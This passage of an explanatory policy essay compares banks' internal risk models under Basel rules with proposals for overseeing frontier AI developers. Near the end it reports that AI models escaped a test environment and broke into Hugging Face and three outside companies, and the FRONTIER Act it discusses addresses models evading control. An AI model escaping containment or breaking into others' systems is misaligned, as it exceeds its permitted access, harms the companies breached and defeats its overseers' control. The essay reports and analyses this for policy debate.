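A bank can easily underestimate defaults by mistake if its data come from good years or contain few defaults. But such errors should not depend on whether the estimate affects the bank's capital requirement, or on how much the bank needs a lower one. Behn and colleagues found that they depended on both. For the same company in the same year, German banks with less capital reported lower PDs. Plosser and Santos found the same pattern in syndicated loans, and Begley and colleagues found a similar one in the VaR that banks reported. The studies use different data and methods, so a flaw in one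 would not explain the results of the others.

The two studies found opposite patterns across borrowers. In Germany, banks understated risk most for the safest borrowers, and Behn and colleagues point out that a small reduction in the estimated probability of default (PD) saves the most capital there. In the syndicated loans, the link between low bank capital and low PDs was stronger for risky borrowers, and Plosser and Santos point out that a bank must reduce those PDs by more to save the same amount. Each explanation is reasonable, but if opposite patterns can both count as signs of strategic understatement, neither is strong evidence of it.

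The interest rates in Germany are more informative. Banks charged higher rates on loans where their estimates of the probability of default (PDs) affected capital requirements, even to the same company in the same year. A bank would have little reason to charge a company more if it really thought the company was safer than other banks did. Someone at the bank therefore seems to have known about risks that the PD did not reflect.

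This evidence also has limits. The register does not record interest rates, so Behn and colleagues had to infer them from repayment patterns and companies' accounts, which they could do for 11,759 annual observations, about 4% of the total. Rates also depend on things other than risk, such as how easily a company can borrow elsewhere.

Behn and colleagues consider two explanations that don't involve deliberate manipulation. One is the "winner's curse", in which the bank whose model is most optimistic about a company may be the one that wins its business. A bank could then end up with loans whose risk its model underestimates, without anyone deliberately lowering its estimates. This fits well with the finding that errors were larger on loans made in the year after the reform than on loans from the year before, and that banks did not reduce the PDs of existing loans when a portfolio moved to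 the new approach. But an overoptimistic bank should win business by charging less, and these banks charged more.

The other explanation is that the models were rigid. A bank had to keep using the model its supervisor had approved, and overriding the results too often would attract attention. But its loan officers could change interest rates whenever they learned something new. If so, the bank knew about the risk but couldn't easily reflect it in the figure that set its capital.

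Loans under the advanced version, where banks estimated more of the inputs, had lower risk weights but higher losses than loans under the foundation version. This suggests that rigidity was not the main cause, since banks with more freedom would then have done better. The evidence on probabilities of default (PDs) alone is less clear, because in the last three years of the study the PDs were further from actual defaults under the foundation version. Banks using the advanced version may have had less need to understate the PD when they could understate the loss given default (LGD), which is harder to check.

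The most likely explanation is a mixture of ordinary error and many small choices in the bank's favour. Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud, and the gap could arise without anyone falsifying anything. A team that builds a model must decide which years of data to include, how to treat missing accounts and how much weight to give bad news about a company's managers. Five defensible choices that each lower the PD by 5% would together lower it by 23%, about the size of the gap in Germany, and a supervisor who reviewed them one by one might accept them all.

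Whether anyone intended the result matters less for the expertise argument. The same 45 banks produced cautious estimates when nothing depended on them, so they had the skill. But the estimates they gave the regulator did not reliably reflect that skill once a lower figure saved the bank money.

### Could supervisors have noticed?

The German central bank held the banks' estimated probabilities of default and the actual defaults. Comparing them across 45 banks requires no knowledge of how the models work, so outsiders could in principle detect the problem. This was harder at the time because supervisors examined each model separately, with few defaults in each, and needed several years of results to distinguish a biased model from bad luck. They also did not have the interest rates.

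Behn and colleagues say their results are consistent with supervisors being either naive or captured by the banks, and they do not try to determine which.

Banks seem to have understated risk less when outside information was available. In Germany the understatement was smaller for the few companies with an external credit rating, which gave supervisors something to compare with the bank's PD. In the syndicated loans, the link between low capital and low PDs was weaker for companies with publicly traded shares, about which more information is available. Differences between banks' estimates can also be useful. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, uses American supervisory data to show that companies pay higher interest when the banks that share a loan disagree more about its risk. Some of that disagreement reflects different models or private information, so a supervisor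 who made every bank report the same figure would lose useful information.

Behn and colleagues doubt that supervisors could solve the problem by writing the models themselves. Once a formula determines how much capital a loan needs, banks will look for loans whose risk it underestimates, no matter who wrote the formula. But a supervisor's model would remove the bank's control over the inputs it now estimates, and Behn and colleagues accept that such a model would probably be less biased.

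### The 2008 crisis and the case for simpler measures

Most banks adopted these models too late for them to have caused the 2008 financial crisis, which critics sometimes blame on them. Basel II took effect in Germany in 2007, and banks there had up to five years to move all their loans to the models. The banks that Mariathasan and Merrouche studied received approval between 2007 and 2010. According to the Institute of Economic Affairs' *Basel RWA and rules of thumb in risk management*, the Institute of International Finance, which represents large banks, has defended the models on the grounds that most banks began using them only in 2008. By then, the American mortgage loans at the centre of the crisis were already going bad.

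The defence is sound for models of ordinary lending, but it does not cover all internal models. Banks had used VaR to set capital for trading losses since the late 1990s. Large American investment banks also used their own models under a separate Securities and Exchange Commission programme, and Weber traces that programme to the influence of the Basel rules.

The crisis also led some regulators to ask whether complicated measures of risk were worth having. *The Dog and the Frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012), a Bank of England paper, compared how well bank failure was predicted by the ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets and by the leverage ratio, which divides capital by total assets and ignores differences in risk. The simpler leverage ratio was the better predictor for large banks in the crisis. Haldane also criticised internal models more broadly as "a subsidy to complexity", a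 phrase McNamara and colleagues quote.

This result counts against risk weights, but it is weaker evidence about the internal ratings-based approach than it may seem, because most of the ratios that banks reported just before the crisis still used Basel I's fixed weights for loans. The comparison mainly shows that those fixed weights were poor at identifying the banks in danger, and their weaknesses were one reason for adopting models.

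Mariathasan and Merrouche examined this more directly in an earlier version of their paper, using data from 2007 to 2010. For banks under Basel II, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure better than the leverage ratio when the risk of a crisis was low, but worse when that risk was high. For other banks, the two ratios did about equally well. The new risk weights therefore contained useful information in normal times but, like the VaR models, were least reliable when a crisis was likely and supervisors needed them most.

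A leverage ratio is hard to manipulate through a model, but it ignores differences in risk even more than fixed weights do. It requires as much capital for a safe government bond as for a loan to a struggling company, so a bank that had to meet only this rule would have good reason to choose the loan.

After the reform, German banks that adopted the new approach increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks that kept fixed weights, and the increase was larger for companies with low estimated probabilities of default. Regulators had wanted banks to favour safer borrowers. But the banks most understated the risk of default for the companies they rated safest, so part of the new lending went to borrowers who were less safe than they appeared. The extra business went to the largest banks, because smaller ones could not afford to build and maintain the models.

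## How regulators limited bank models, and where they did not

Regulators responded to these weaknesses by barring models for some risks, limiting how far a model could lower a bank's required capital, setting harder tests for trading models and sending inspectors into banks. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, also built its own models. Since 2025 it has been loosening some of these limits.

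### Barring models for some risks

In December 2017 the Basel Committee agreed to end the use of internal models for operational risk, the risk of losses from fraud, lawsuits, failed computer systems and similar events. Under Basel II, a large bank could estimate its operational losses in a year so bad that only one in 1,000 would be worse. Few banks had more than a decade or two of records, so neither the bank nor its supervisor could properly check the estimate. The committee replaced the models with a formula that relies mainly on a bank's income. The formula leaves the bank little discretion, but income is a crude guide to the risk of fraud. Travis Hill, who chairs the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank regulator, has "some skepticism that regulators can accurately measure operational risk" with such a formula, Banking Dive reports.

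The package also restricted models of lending. Banks may no longer estimate the loss given default on loans to other banks or to companies with annual revenue above €500 million, though they may still estimate the probability of default. Such borrowers seldom default, so banks have little data. An earlier draft, from 2016, would have barred models altogether for some of these loans. *Basel plans modelling curb for billions in credit RWAs* quotes Thomas Hoenig, then at the FDIC, as saying that the internal ratings-based approach was "usually gamed pretty easily".

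*Basel III portends A-IRB retreat* forecasts that large international banks would still use the advanced version for 29.4% of their credit-risk-weighted assets. The committee also failed to agree on any change for loans to governments, although its 2013 exercise had found that banks disagreed more about governments than about any other borrowers.

The committee set a minimum PD of 0.05% for most other borrowers. That minimum would have done little to correct the understatement in Germany, where even the safest group of loans had an average reported PD of 0.06%.

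### The output floor

The output floor limits how much all of a bank's models together can lower its capital requirement. The bank's risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5% of what the standardised approach would give. If a bank's models give risk-weighted assets of 50 and the standardised approach gives 100, the bank must use 72.5, which raises its capital requirement by 45%. If its models give 80, the floor has no effect.

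The floor works much like the cap in the economists' model of delegation. The supervisor doesn't have to find the error in a bank's model, or even read the model, because once the bank reaches the floor, a lower estimated probability of default (PD) no longer reduces the capital it must hold.

The floor does less to limit moderate understatement. If a bank's accurate figure would be 90, against a standardised figure of 100, the bank could understate its risk by 15%, report 76.5 and stay above the floor. The German study implied an understatement close to that size.

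The floor also brings back the problem that models were meant to solve. At a bank bound by the floor, a loan with a standardised weight of 100% needs capital of 5.8 per 100 lent (72.5% of 8), however safe the borrower is. In the earlier two-company example, the safe loan would return about 16% on that capital and the risky one 36%, so the bank would again prefer the risky borrower. Regulators partly addressed this by making the standardised weights more detailed. The level of the floor was a political compromise, since the committee had consulted on levels from 60% to 90%.

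### Harder tests for trading models

The committee had acted sooner on trading losses. In 2009 it added a second capital charge based on stressed value-at-risk (VaR), which a bank calculates for its current positions using market data from a year of severe financial stress. If ordinary VaR is 10, stressed VaR is 25, and both are multiplied by three, required capital rises from 30 to 105. The crisis year stays in the sample even during a calm period. But banks still calculate stressed VaR with their own models, so a formula that halved every price movement, as JPMorgan's did, could halve the stressed figure too.

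A later set of rules, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, replaced VaR with expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days. Two trading desks can have the same VaR of 10 even if one would lose 12 on its worst days and the other 60, but their expected shortfalls would differ. The change makes almost no difference if returns are normally distributed, because expected shortfall is then 2.34 standard deviations and the old 1% VaR is 2.33, but it raises the charge for portfolios with rare, very large losses.

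The review also made banks qualify to use their own risk models one trading desk at a time. Each day the bank calculates the desk's profit twice, once with the risk model, given how prices moved, and once with the full pricing systems it uses to value its positions. If the model leaves out something important, the two figures diverge.

The rules use two statistics to compare the two series over 250 days. The first is their rank correlation, where 0.80 or more is a clear pass and anything below 0.70 is a fail. The second is the largest gap between their distributions of profits and losses, where 0.09 or less is a clear pass and anything above 0.12 is a fail. A desk that fails either test must use the standardised approach, and one that fails neither but does not clearly pass both is subject to a surcharge. A desk must also use the standardised approach if its losses exceed the 1% VaR on more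 than 12 days in a year.

These tests would be hard to pass with an error like JPMorgan's. If a model halved every daily profit and loss, the order of good and bad days would stay the same, so the rank correlation would be perfect. But if profits were normally distributed, the gap between the distributions would be about 0.16, well into the failing range. A supervisor can run this comparison without knowing how to price a credit derivative. However, the comparison relies on the bank's pricing systems being right, so it would not reveal an error common to both sets of figures.

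### The European Central Bank's inspections

The European Central Bank (ECB) became the direct supervisor of the euro area's largest banks in 2014 and inherited models that national authorities had approved. It began reviewing those models in 2016. According to the ECB, the review included 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks.

The ECB (2021) announced more than 5,000 findings, an average of about 25 per investigation. Corrections raised risk-weighted assets by 12%, or about €275 billion, for the models investigated. At the 8% minimum, that adds €22 billion to required capital. *ECB's models review heaped €275bn of extra RWAs on banks* reports that banks' core capital ratios fell by an average of 0.71 percentage points.

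According to the ECB, about a third of the findings had a material effect on capital, governance or risk control. Almost every investigation of a credit model found serious weaknesses in the estimates of loss given default, the share of a loan that a bank loses when the borrower defaults. Those estimates are hard to check from outside because a bank may need years to recover what it can from the borrower.

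The review is good evidence that outsiders can find errors in complicated models when they have access and enough time. It is much weaker evidence of how wrong the average model was, because the ECB chose the topics that it thought contributed most to unjustified differences between banks. A higher figure also does not prove that a bank had skewed its estimates to its own advantage, because some of the corrections only made banks in different countries apply the same rules in the same way.

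The main drawback is that the work took about five years, and a bank can change its portfolio or model soon after the inspectors leave.

### Rules for checking models inside the bank

American regulators relied more on rules for how banks should check themselves. In April 2011 the Fed and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from a faulty or misused model. They asked banks for "effective challenge", meaning criticism of a model by informed people independent of its builders. Under the guidance, reviewers needed expertise, a reason to object and the standing to make others act on their objections. Banks were also supposed to compare their models' predictions with actual results.

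The guidance had been in force for nine months when JPMorgan adopted its faulty spreadsheet model, which the bank's own reviewers had approved. The guidance required reviewers to challenge models, but it could not ensure that they did this well, especially when traders and managers were waiting for a lower risk figure.

On 17 April 2026 the Fed, the OCC and the FDIC replaced the guidance on model risk management. The new version, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The law firm Davis Polk describes it as more principles-based. The agencies also withdrew related documents, including the OCC's handbook for examiners on the subject (Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks*, 2026).

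Under the new version, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026), supervisors will criticise a bank for departing from the guidance only if poor management of models is linked to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. This lets banks spend less effort on models that matter little, which is a sensible aim. But it also makes it harder for an examiner to object early, when a bank's process is weak but nothing has yet gone wrong, as with JPMorgan's spreadsheet in January 2012.

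The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (AI that acts with some independence), according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. The agencies plan to request information about such models separately.

### The Federal Reserve's own models

The Fed's stress tests bear most directly on the claim that outsiders cannot model a bank. In early 2009, regulators tested 19 of the largest US banking groups against a deeper recession than forecasters expected. They projected losses of about $600 billion over two years and told ten of the groups to raise a total of about $75 billion in capital. This first test relied heavily on the banks' own estimates, which supervisors challenged and adjusted. The Fed later built its own models of losses and income, which it runs on detailed data that banks must submit.

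Each year the Fed projects the banks' balance sheets a little over two years ahead, through an imaginary recession in which unemployment reaches at least 10%. Since 2020 the result has set part of each bank's requirement, called the stress capital buffer. The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) gives the formula:

buffer = the larger of 2.5% and (largest projected fall in the capital ratio + four quarters of dividends)

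If a bank's capital ratio is projected to fall by 2.8 percentage points and its dividends equal 0.6% of risk-weighted assets, its buffer is 3.4% of those assets. If the projected fall is 1.6 points, the sum is 2.2%, so the 2.5% minimum applies.

Those two falls are the Fed's actual projections for the tested banks as a group in 2024 and 2026. The 2026 figure was the smallest since the buffer began, and the largest banks all passed. The Levy Economics Institute attributes the improvement to higher projected income, not lower losses. High interest rates increase what banks earn, and the test counts that income but not the full fall in the value of bonds the banks already own. The scenario also assumes interest rates fall in a recession.

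Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, had lost heavily on bonds as rates rose. The Fed had not yet included it in its stress test, and scenarios with falling rates would probably have missed the bank's main weakness anyway. An outsider's model can miss risks just as a bank's can, but the Fed, unlike a bank, gains nothing by understating them.

The tests therefore refute the claim that only a bank can model its own losses. They do not show that the Fed's models are accurate, because no recession since 2009 has closely matched the scenarios, and in 2020 the government supported borrowers on a huge scale. The Fed still needs the banks' data, but it has shown that it can interpret the data without relying on the banks' judgement.

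Banks have complained mainly about opacity and volatility. The Fed did not publish its models in full, so a bank could not predict its requirement or point out mistakes before the result took effect. The requirement could also change considerably from year to year, which made it hard to plan dividends and lending. In December 2024 the Fed announced that it would revise the tests. Industry groups sued it the same month for more transparency and a say in how it made the rules, according to 鲍's article *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

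The Fed proposed in April 2025 to average each bank's stress test results over two years. In October it proposed to publish its models every year and invite comments on the scenarios and on any important change to the models (Federal Reserve 2025). In February 2026 it froze the existing buffers until 2027 so that it could calculate the next ones with models that took comments into account. Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the board adopted the changes by six votes to one on 30 September 2026. Averaging starts in 2028.

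The Fed expects the changes to reduce the yearly volatility of requirements by about half, which matches simple arithmetic. The two-year average moves by half the difference between the newest result and the one it replaces, so if each year's result is independent of the last, a typical change is half as large. But averaging also delays the response when risk rises. If the projected fall jumped from 1.6 points to 3.6 because banks had become riskier, the average in the first year would be only 2.6.

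There is a strong case for publishing the Fed's models. The Fed can make a spreadsheet error just as JPMorgan can, and outside experts can correct the models only if they can see them. Two industry groups said in a joint statement that openness would make the tests more accurate and help banks plan.

Michael Barr, the Fed governor who voted against the changes, thinks they will weaken the tests. In February he had argued that a formal comment process would make the tests "stagnate" and that the freeze showed this was already happening (Barr, 2026, *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*). A published model is also easier to exploit. If many banks find the same assets whose risk the model underestimates, the whole system becomes exposed to its error.

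Barr would prefer to separate stress test results from binding capital requirements, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Governor Recommends Alternative to Proposed Stress Test Changes*. The Fed could then change its scenarios quickly without changing how much capital a bank must hold. This would weaken the banks' argument for advance comment, but it would also remove the test's most direct effect on their capital.

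### Where the rules stand in late 2026

The United States has not yet written the 2017 Basel package into its rules. Its regulators proposed a version in July 2023 that would have raised the largest banks' required core capital by 19%, according to the estimate in Simpson Thacher (2026). After strong opposition from banks, Barr, then the Fed's head of supervision, outlined a milder version in September 2024, with an increase of about 9% for the very largest. Neither version took effect. On 19 March 2026 the agencies proposed a third, and their staff estimated that, together with a companion change to the surcharge on the largest banks, it would reduce the requirement by 2.4%.

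Michelle Bowman, who now leads supervision at the Fed, told Congress on 1 December 2026 that she expected the board to approve final rules by the end of the year, Schroeder (2026) reported for Reuters.

The March proposal is stricter than Basel about models of lending and more generous about models of trading.

| Rules | Models for lending | Models for trading losses | Limit on the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
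| Basel package of 2017 | Allowed, with exceptions | Allowed desk by desk | Total at least 72.5% of the standardised figure |
| Current US rules for the largest banks | Required alongside the standardised approach | Allowed for the firm as a whole | The higher of the two totals counts |
| US proposal of March 2026 | None | Allowed desk by desk | No floor |

Bowman (2026), in *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals*, calls the removal of credit models the proposal's most significant departure from Basel, and points out that it leaves American banks with higher charges than their foreign competitors. American banks lose less from it than this suggests. Moore & Van Allen's *Capital Recalibration* explains that the largest must already calculate their capital with both models and the standardised method and use the more demanding result, so a low estimate from a credit model could not take them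 below the standardised total. *US credit risk modellers prepare for life after IRB* describes chief risk officers who were reluctant to keep paying for models that regulators were expected to abolish.

The proposal still leaves banks some judgement about credit risk. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2026), Anna Lee Hewko, a senior official, says that requirements for corporate loans would vary with banks' own assessments of the borrower. Basel gives a lower weight to companies that a bank judges to be investment grade, meaning fairly safe. Where regulators do not use external ratings, the company must also have publicly traded securities. The US proposal would extend better treatment to companies without such securities. Bowman defends this as a fair adjustment for American law, which bars the use of external credit ratings in capital rules. The change would also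 remove an outside check of the kind that seemed to restrain banks in the study of syndicated loans.

For trading, the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) adopts expected shortfall and describes the standardised approach as a "credible fallback" where a bank cannot use a model. Barr (2026), in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals*, objects that the proposal drops the output floor and turns the standardised figure into a cap. If trading were a bank's only business, the results would be:

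| Model figure | Standardised figure | Required under Basel | Required under the US proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 72.5 | 50 |
| 80 | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| 120 | 100 | 120 | 100 |

If a bank's requirement were the lower of its model's figure and the standardised one, the requirement would fall on average even if nobody deliberately lowered an estimate. Suppose the right figure is 100, and the model and the standardised approach are each equally likely to give 80 or 120, independently of each other. The lower of the two is 80 three times out of four, so it averages 90.

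The best defence of this arrangement is that other rules cover the same risk. Fed staff told the board that the proposal as a whole would raise requirements for trading and operational risk, while the new stress tests would project smaller losses from both, so the changes would roughly offset each other. That makes the stress test more important as a check on trading models, in the same year that the board agreed to smooth the test's results.

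The wider disagreement is about how much capital banks need. Bowman argues that excessive requirements restrict credit and push lending to firms that regulators oversee less closely. Fed staff said that the chance of bank failures and crises could rise, but by "an immaterial amount", and that requirements would remain at least as strict as before the pandemic. They estimated that the March proposals and the stress-test changes would together reduce the largest banks' required core capital by 4.8%. Barr also includes a recent easing of the leverage ratio, and calculates a cut of 6%, or $60 billion, in a slightly broader measure of capital for the eight most important banks. He counted more than 20 material departures from Basel that lower capital, and warned that other countries might follow.

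Other countries had already been waiting for the United States. The European Union applied most of the package from January 2025, with an output floor that rises in steps from 50% to 72.5% in 2030. But the European Commission postponed the trading-book rules by a year in 2024 and again in 2025, moving them to January 2027, so that European banks would not face them before their American competitors did. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority delayed its version of the package to 1 January 2027 and proposed delaying the part that covers trading models by another year.

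Regulators that still let banks use their own models for trading risk will have to approve and monitor them desk by desk, which requires more skilled staff than a single approval for the whole bank. Barr reports that the Fed has cut its supervisory staff by more than 30%.

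## How the two precedents are used in the debate over AI oversight

The best-known statement of the expertise argument about AI came from Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, on NBC's *Meet the Press* in May 2023. He said he would rather the AI companies set "reasonable boundaries" themselves, because "there's no way a non-industry person can understand what is possible". According to Futurism's *What could possibly go wrong?*, he added, "There's no one in the government who could get it right."

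This is the argument in its strongest form, although Schmidt was talking about who should write the rules, which is slightly different from who should check the products. He also left some room for government. Hetzner (2023), in *Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation to Big Tech*, reports that Schmidt objected to "premature regulation" and wanted the main companies to agree to avoid a "race to the bottom". Schmidt had chaired a federal commission that in 2021 recommended spending $40 billion on developing AI, so he evidently thought that a public body with the right members could make sound judgements about the technology.

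### Weaker versions in the current debate

Few people now defend the argument in that form, but many accept its first premise, including some who want strict oversight. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, set out a moderate version in June 2026, when he was about to join OpenAI. In *What Should Be Done*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he argues that nobody quite knows how to write an excellent safety standard for AI, and that the leading developers are currently best placed to write a good one. He wants private auditors, licensed by government, to check that the developers follow it.

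Ball doubts that the government could do this work itself. He knew of nobody in the administration with experience of frontier AI. Officials had hired a new head for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government office that tests AI models, and fired him within days. Agencies also pay less than developers and are slow to buy computing power. These are good reasons to doubt what the US government could do in mid-2026, but more money and better management would solve most of these problems, as they would the FAA's trouble keeping engineers.

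Mark Thomas, a law student at Harvard, argues in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026) that much of what an overseer needs to know is either a trade secret or tacit knowledge that insiders have never written down. Money would not easily solve this problem.

Andrew Freedman and Gillian Hadfield want outsiders to check developers, but they agree that most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies. Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for licensed private checks, and Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, helped develop the idea. In *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) also write that independent testing groups such as METR and Apollo Research, together with cybersecurity and audit firms, already have much of the relevant knowledge. If they are right, the strongest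 version of the expertise argument is false for AI, and outsiders lack access and enough experts.

### The same premise with the opposite conclusion

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) accepts a stronger premise than Ball does. It argues that the expertise needed to evaluate frontier AI "accumulates where development happens and nowhere else", and that each year of progress widens the gap between developers and outsiders. Yet it concludes from the 737 MAX that developers should not be left to assess themselves.

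Their reasoning rests on the normalization of deviance, an idea the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed from the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers had seen erosion in the shuttle's seals on earlier flights. Each safe return made the erosion look more acceptable, until people who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that it was unsafe. This can happen even among competent people acting in good faith, because they can persuade themselves each time that a little more risk is acceptable.

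Barkett and colleagues look for four causes of such drift among AI developers and find them all: pressure to produce, false comfort from past success, information that fails to reach decision-makers, and overseers who grow too close to the industry. If they are right, a developer's superior knowledge offers little protection, since its staff can use that knowledge to justify the next step as easily as to question it. This challenges the expertise argument's unstated premise that experts will report what they know.

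Their account of the 737 MAX is accurate in outline but oversimplified in two places. They describe the FAA as having a "self-certification regime", although the agency kept legal responsibility, issued the type certificate and initially retained most of the certification plans. They also write that Boeing's engineers "knew the risks" and that the company's culture overrode them. Congress's response suggests that the causes were more mixed, since the 2020 Act's check on manufacturers' assumptions about pilots addresses honest mistakes as much as ignored warnings.

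The paper's evidence about AI is also limited, as Barkett and colleagues acknowledge. They chose three well-documented disasters, which can show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. Developers' changes to their safety policies might be a sign of drift or of learning. For future work, Barkett and colleagues suggest testing whether these changes follow new safety findings, which would indicate learning, or competitors' moves, which would indicate drift.

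One proposal is to use outside evaluators who can get access without the developer's cooperation, take no money from the companies they assess, and publish their findings. The model is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of both the FAA and industry. The NTSB is a good precedent for publishing what went wrong, but it investigates accidents after they happen, as it did with the 787's battery fires, so it is a poor precedent for clearing a product in advance.

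The recommendation to use independent evaluators is also hard to reconcile with the premise that only developers have the necessary expertise, because the evaluators would then lack it. The proposal makes sense only if checking a model takes less knowledge than building one, or if evaluators can hire people who used to build models.

### An industry body under a government agency

Thomas proposes a supervised self-regulatory organization. His precedent is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), not banks' internal models. Every American brokerage firm must join FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for its members. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves those rules and can change them.

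Under Thomas's proposal for AI, Congress would create a new supervising agency and require every developer above a certain size to join an industry body. The body would build on the Frontier Model Forum, an association that he says already includes every major US developer except xAI. Each member would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors. Developers would lend research and safety staff to the committees that write the rules for audits.

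In his example, a new model scores above a set threshold on a test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer must then run further tests and submit the results before release. If it releases the model without doing so, the industry body can suspend the model and fine the developer. If the industry body does nothing, the agency can go to court.

The argument is strongest on competition. A developer that spends longer on safety releases its models later and may lose customers and investors. Thomas points to Anthropic, which dropped a safety commitment, saying it made little sense to be bound alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Mandatory membership would hold all developers to the same rules, and the law would protect them from antitrust claims when they agreed on standards. Small changes, such as an updated benchmark, could take effect immediately, though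 the agency could suspend them later.

Thomas describes FINRA fairly and includes its failures, such as missing Bernie Madoff's fraud among thousands of brokers. But FINRA ordinarily polices kinds of misconduct already known to be harmful, such as fraud and bad record-keeping. An AI body would have to work out which capabilities are dangerous and which tests reveal them, and its members would have a commercial interest in the answers.

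Aviation is a closer precedent for regulators borrowing staff from industry, and a less encouraging one. A Boeing employee co-chaired the committee that led the FAA to expand Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). The SEC's record is also mixed, since it let large investment banks use their own risk models before 2008.

FINRA has more than 3,000 members, and Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen. An agency could watch a dozen firms closely, but each would have far more influence than a typical broker. The SEC requires a majority of FINRA's directors to be independent of the industry. If twelve developers each had a seat, an AI body would need at least 13 independent directors to meet the same standard, and all 13 would have to understand the subject well enough to outvote the developers' directors.

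### Licensed private verifiers

Hadfield, Ball and Fathom favour independent verification organizations (IVOs). Government would decide how much risk is acceptable and license private bodies to check whether developers meet that standard. The IVOs would compete with one another and could improve their methods without waiting for a new law.

Hadfield objects to the obvious alternative, giving CAISI more money to run the tests, on the grounds that "the tests don't exist yet" (*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, Washington Examiner, 2026). Outsiders can learn a lot by attacking a model to find its weaknesses, but nobody can say when they have done enough to call it safe. She expects a market for verification to draw talent and investment into the problem. Her argument differs from the usual one about expertise because, if the science is missing, developers do not have it either, and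 their claim to know best is weaker than Boeing's was about an ordinary airliner.

Supporters of IVOs disagree about what the verifiers should do first. Ball would start by having them check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. He accepts the criticism that this leaves the developer's standard in place, but thinks the verifiers would learn enough over a few years to help write a better one. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* proposes that verifiers examine the model with their own tools from the beginning, whatever the developer has promised, and compares this work to a crash test.

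Both precedents appear in the case for independent verification organizations (IVOs). Freedman and Hadfield write that Boeing would not be alone in deciding whether an aircraft with a structural problem was ready to fly. This is true of a new design, though Boeing's employees made most of the findings behind the 737 MAX's certificate. It became much less true of individual aircraft less than three weeks before their article appeared, when Boeing regained full authority to certify its 737 MAXs and 787s.

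They also claim that every other high-stakes industry has independent institutions to protect the public. This claim is too broad because American railroads and offshore rig owners do some of their own certification.

Freedman and Hadfield say the public knows about recent AI incidents only because the developers chose to disclose them. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. The claim seems right for Anthropic's case, which nobody detected at the time. But by Freedman and Hadfield's own account, Hugging Face's security team had noticed the suspicious activity, so OpenAI did not fully control whether the news came out.

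Ball has likened the arrangement to bank supervision. The comparison fits best on scope, because he wants oversight to cover the developer as a whole, including its internal use of AI, instead of approving one model at a time. It fits less well on independence, because a bank's supervisor is a public body that the bank does not hire. An IVO is closer to a company's financial auditor, the comparison Ball uses in his Hyperdimensional essay.

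### The FRONTIER Act and the state laws

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the most developed version of the IVO model on 23 July 2026. Their bill concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve help with a weapon, a serious crime or cyberattack committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

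The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would base a developer's duties on its revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending would have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it followed the framework. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would also have to retain a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) to judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. The bill combines Ball's starting point with part of what Fathom wants.

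An IVO could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems. It would report at least every six months, sending each report to the developer and the government at the same time. Sending reports to both at once would avoid one fault of ODA at Boeing, where company managers stood between the authorized representatives and the FAA's specialists.

The standard is loose, since a model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of both. An under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, but each IVO would propose its own benchmarks and methods. The under secretary could license an IVO only after finding every part of its plan adequate. Someone in government would therefore need to be able to judge whether a test is adequate, even though part of the appeal of using IVOs is that government doesn't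 need that expertise. The bill provides for expert panels to advise on licences.

The states have moved more cautiously. Connecticut passed a law in spring 2026 that lets its consumer-protection department approve up to five IVOs in a multi-year pilot. Participation is voluntary, and certification would help a company defend itself in court without fully protecting it. Virginia ordered a study. California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, would have shielded certified developers from some lawsuits, but it failed. BillTrack50 reports that the FRONTIER Act would override state laws that impose new duties on developers for risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting.

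AI developers now accept outside checks in principle. Anthropic, for example, wrote in June that "self-assessment is not enough". Developers disagree about who should set the standard, and OpenAI's position leaves them the most control. The comparison below relies mostly on Fathom, which promotes its own model of oversight.

| Proposal, 2026 | Who sets the safety standard | Who does the checking | Who can stop a dangerous model |
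|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Government sets only the method for audits | An auditor that the developer retains, without a government licence | Nobody in government, whose role is advisory |
| Anthropic | Government | Qualified evaluators, with licensing and safeguards against shopping for lenient ones | Government |
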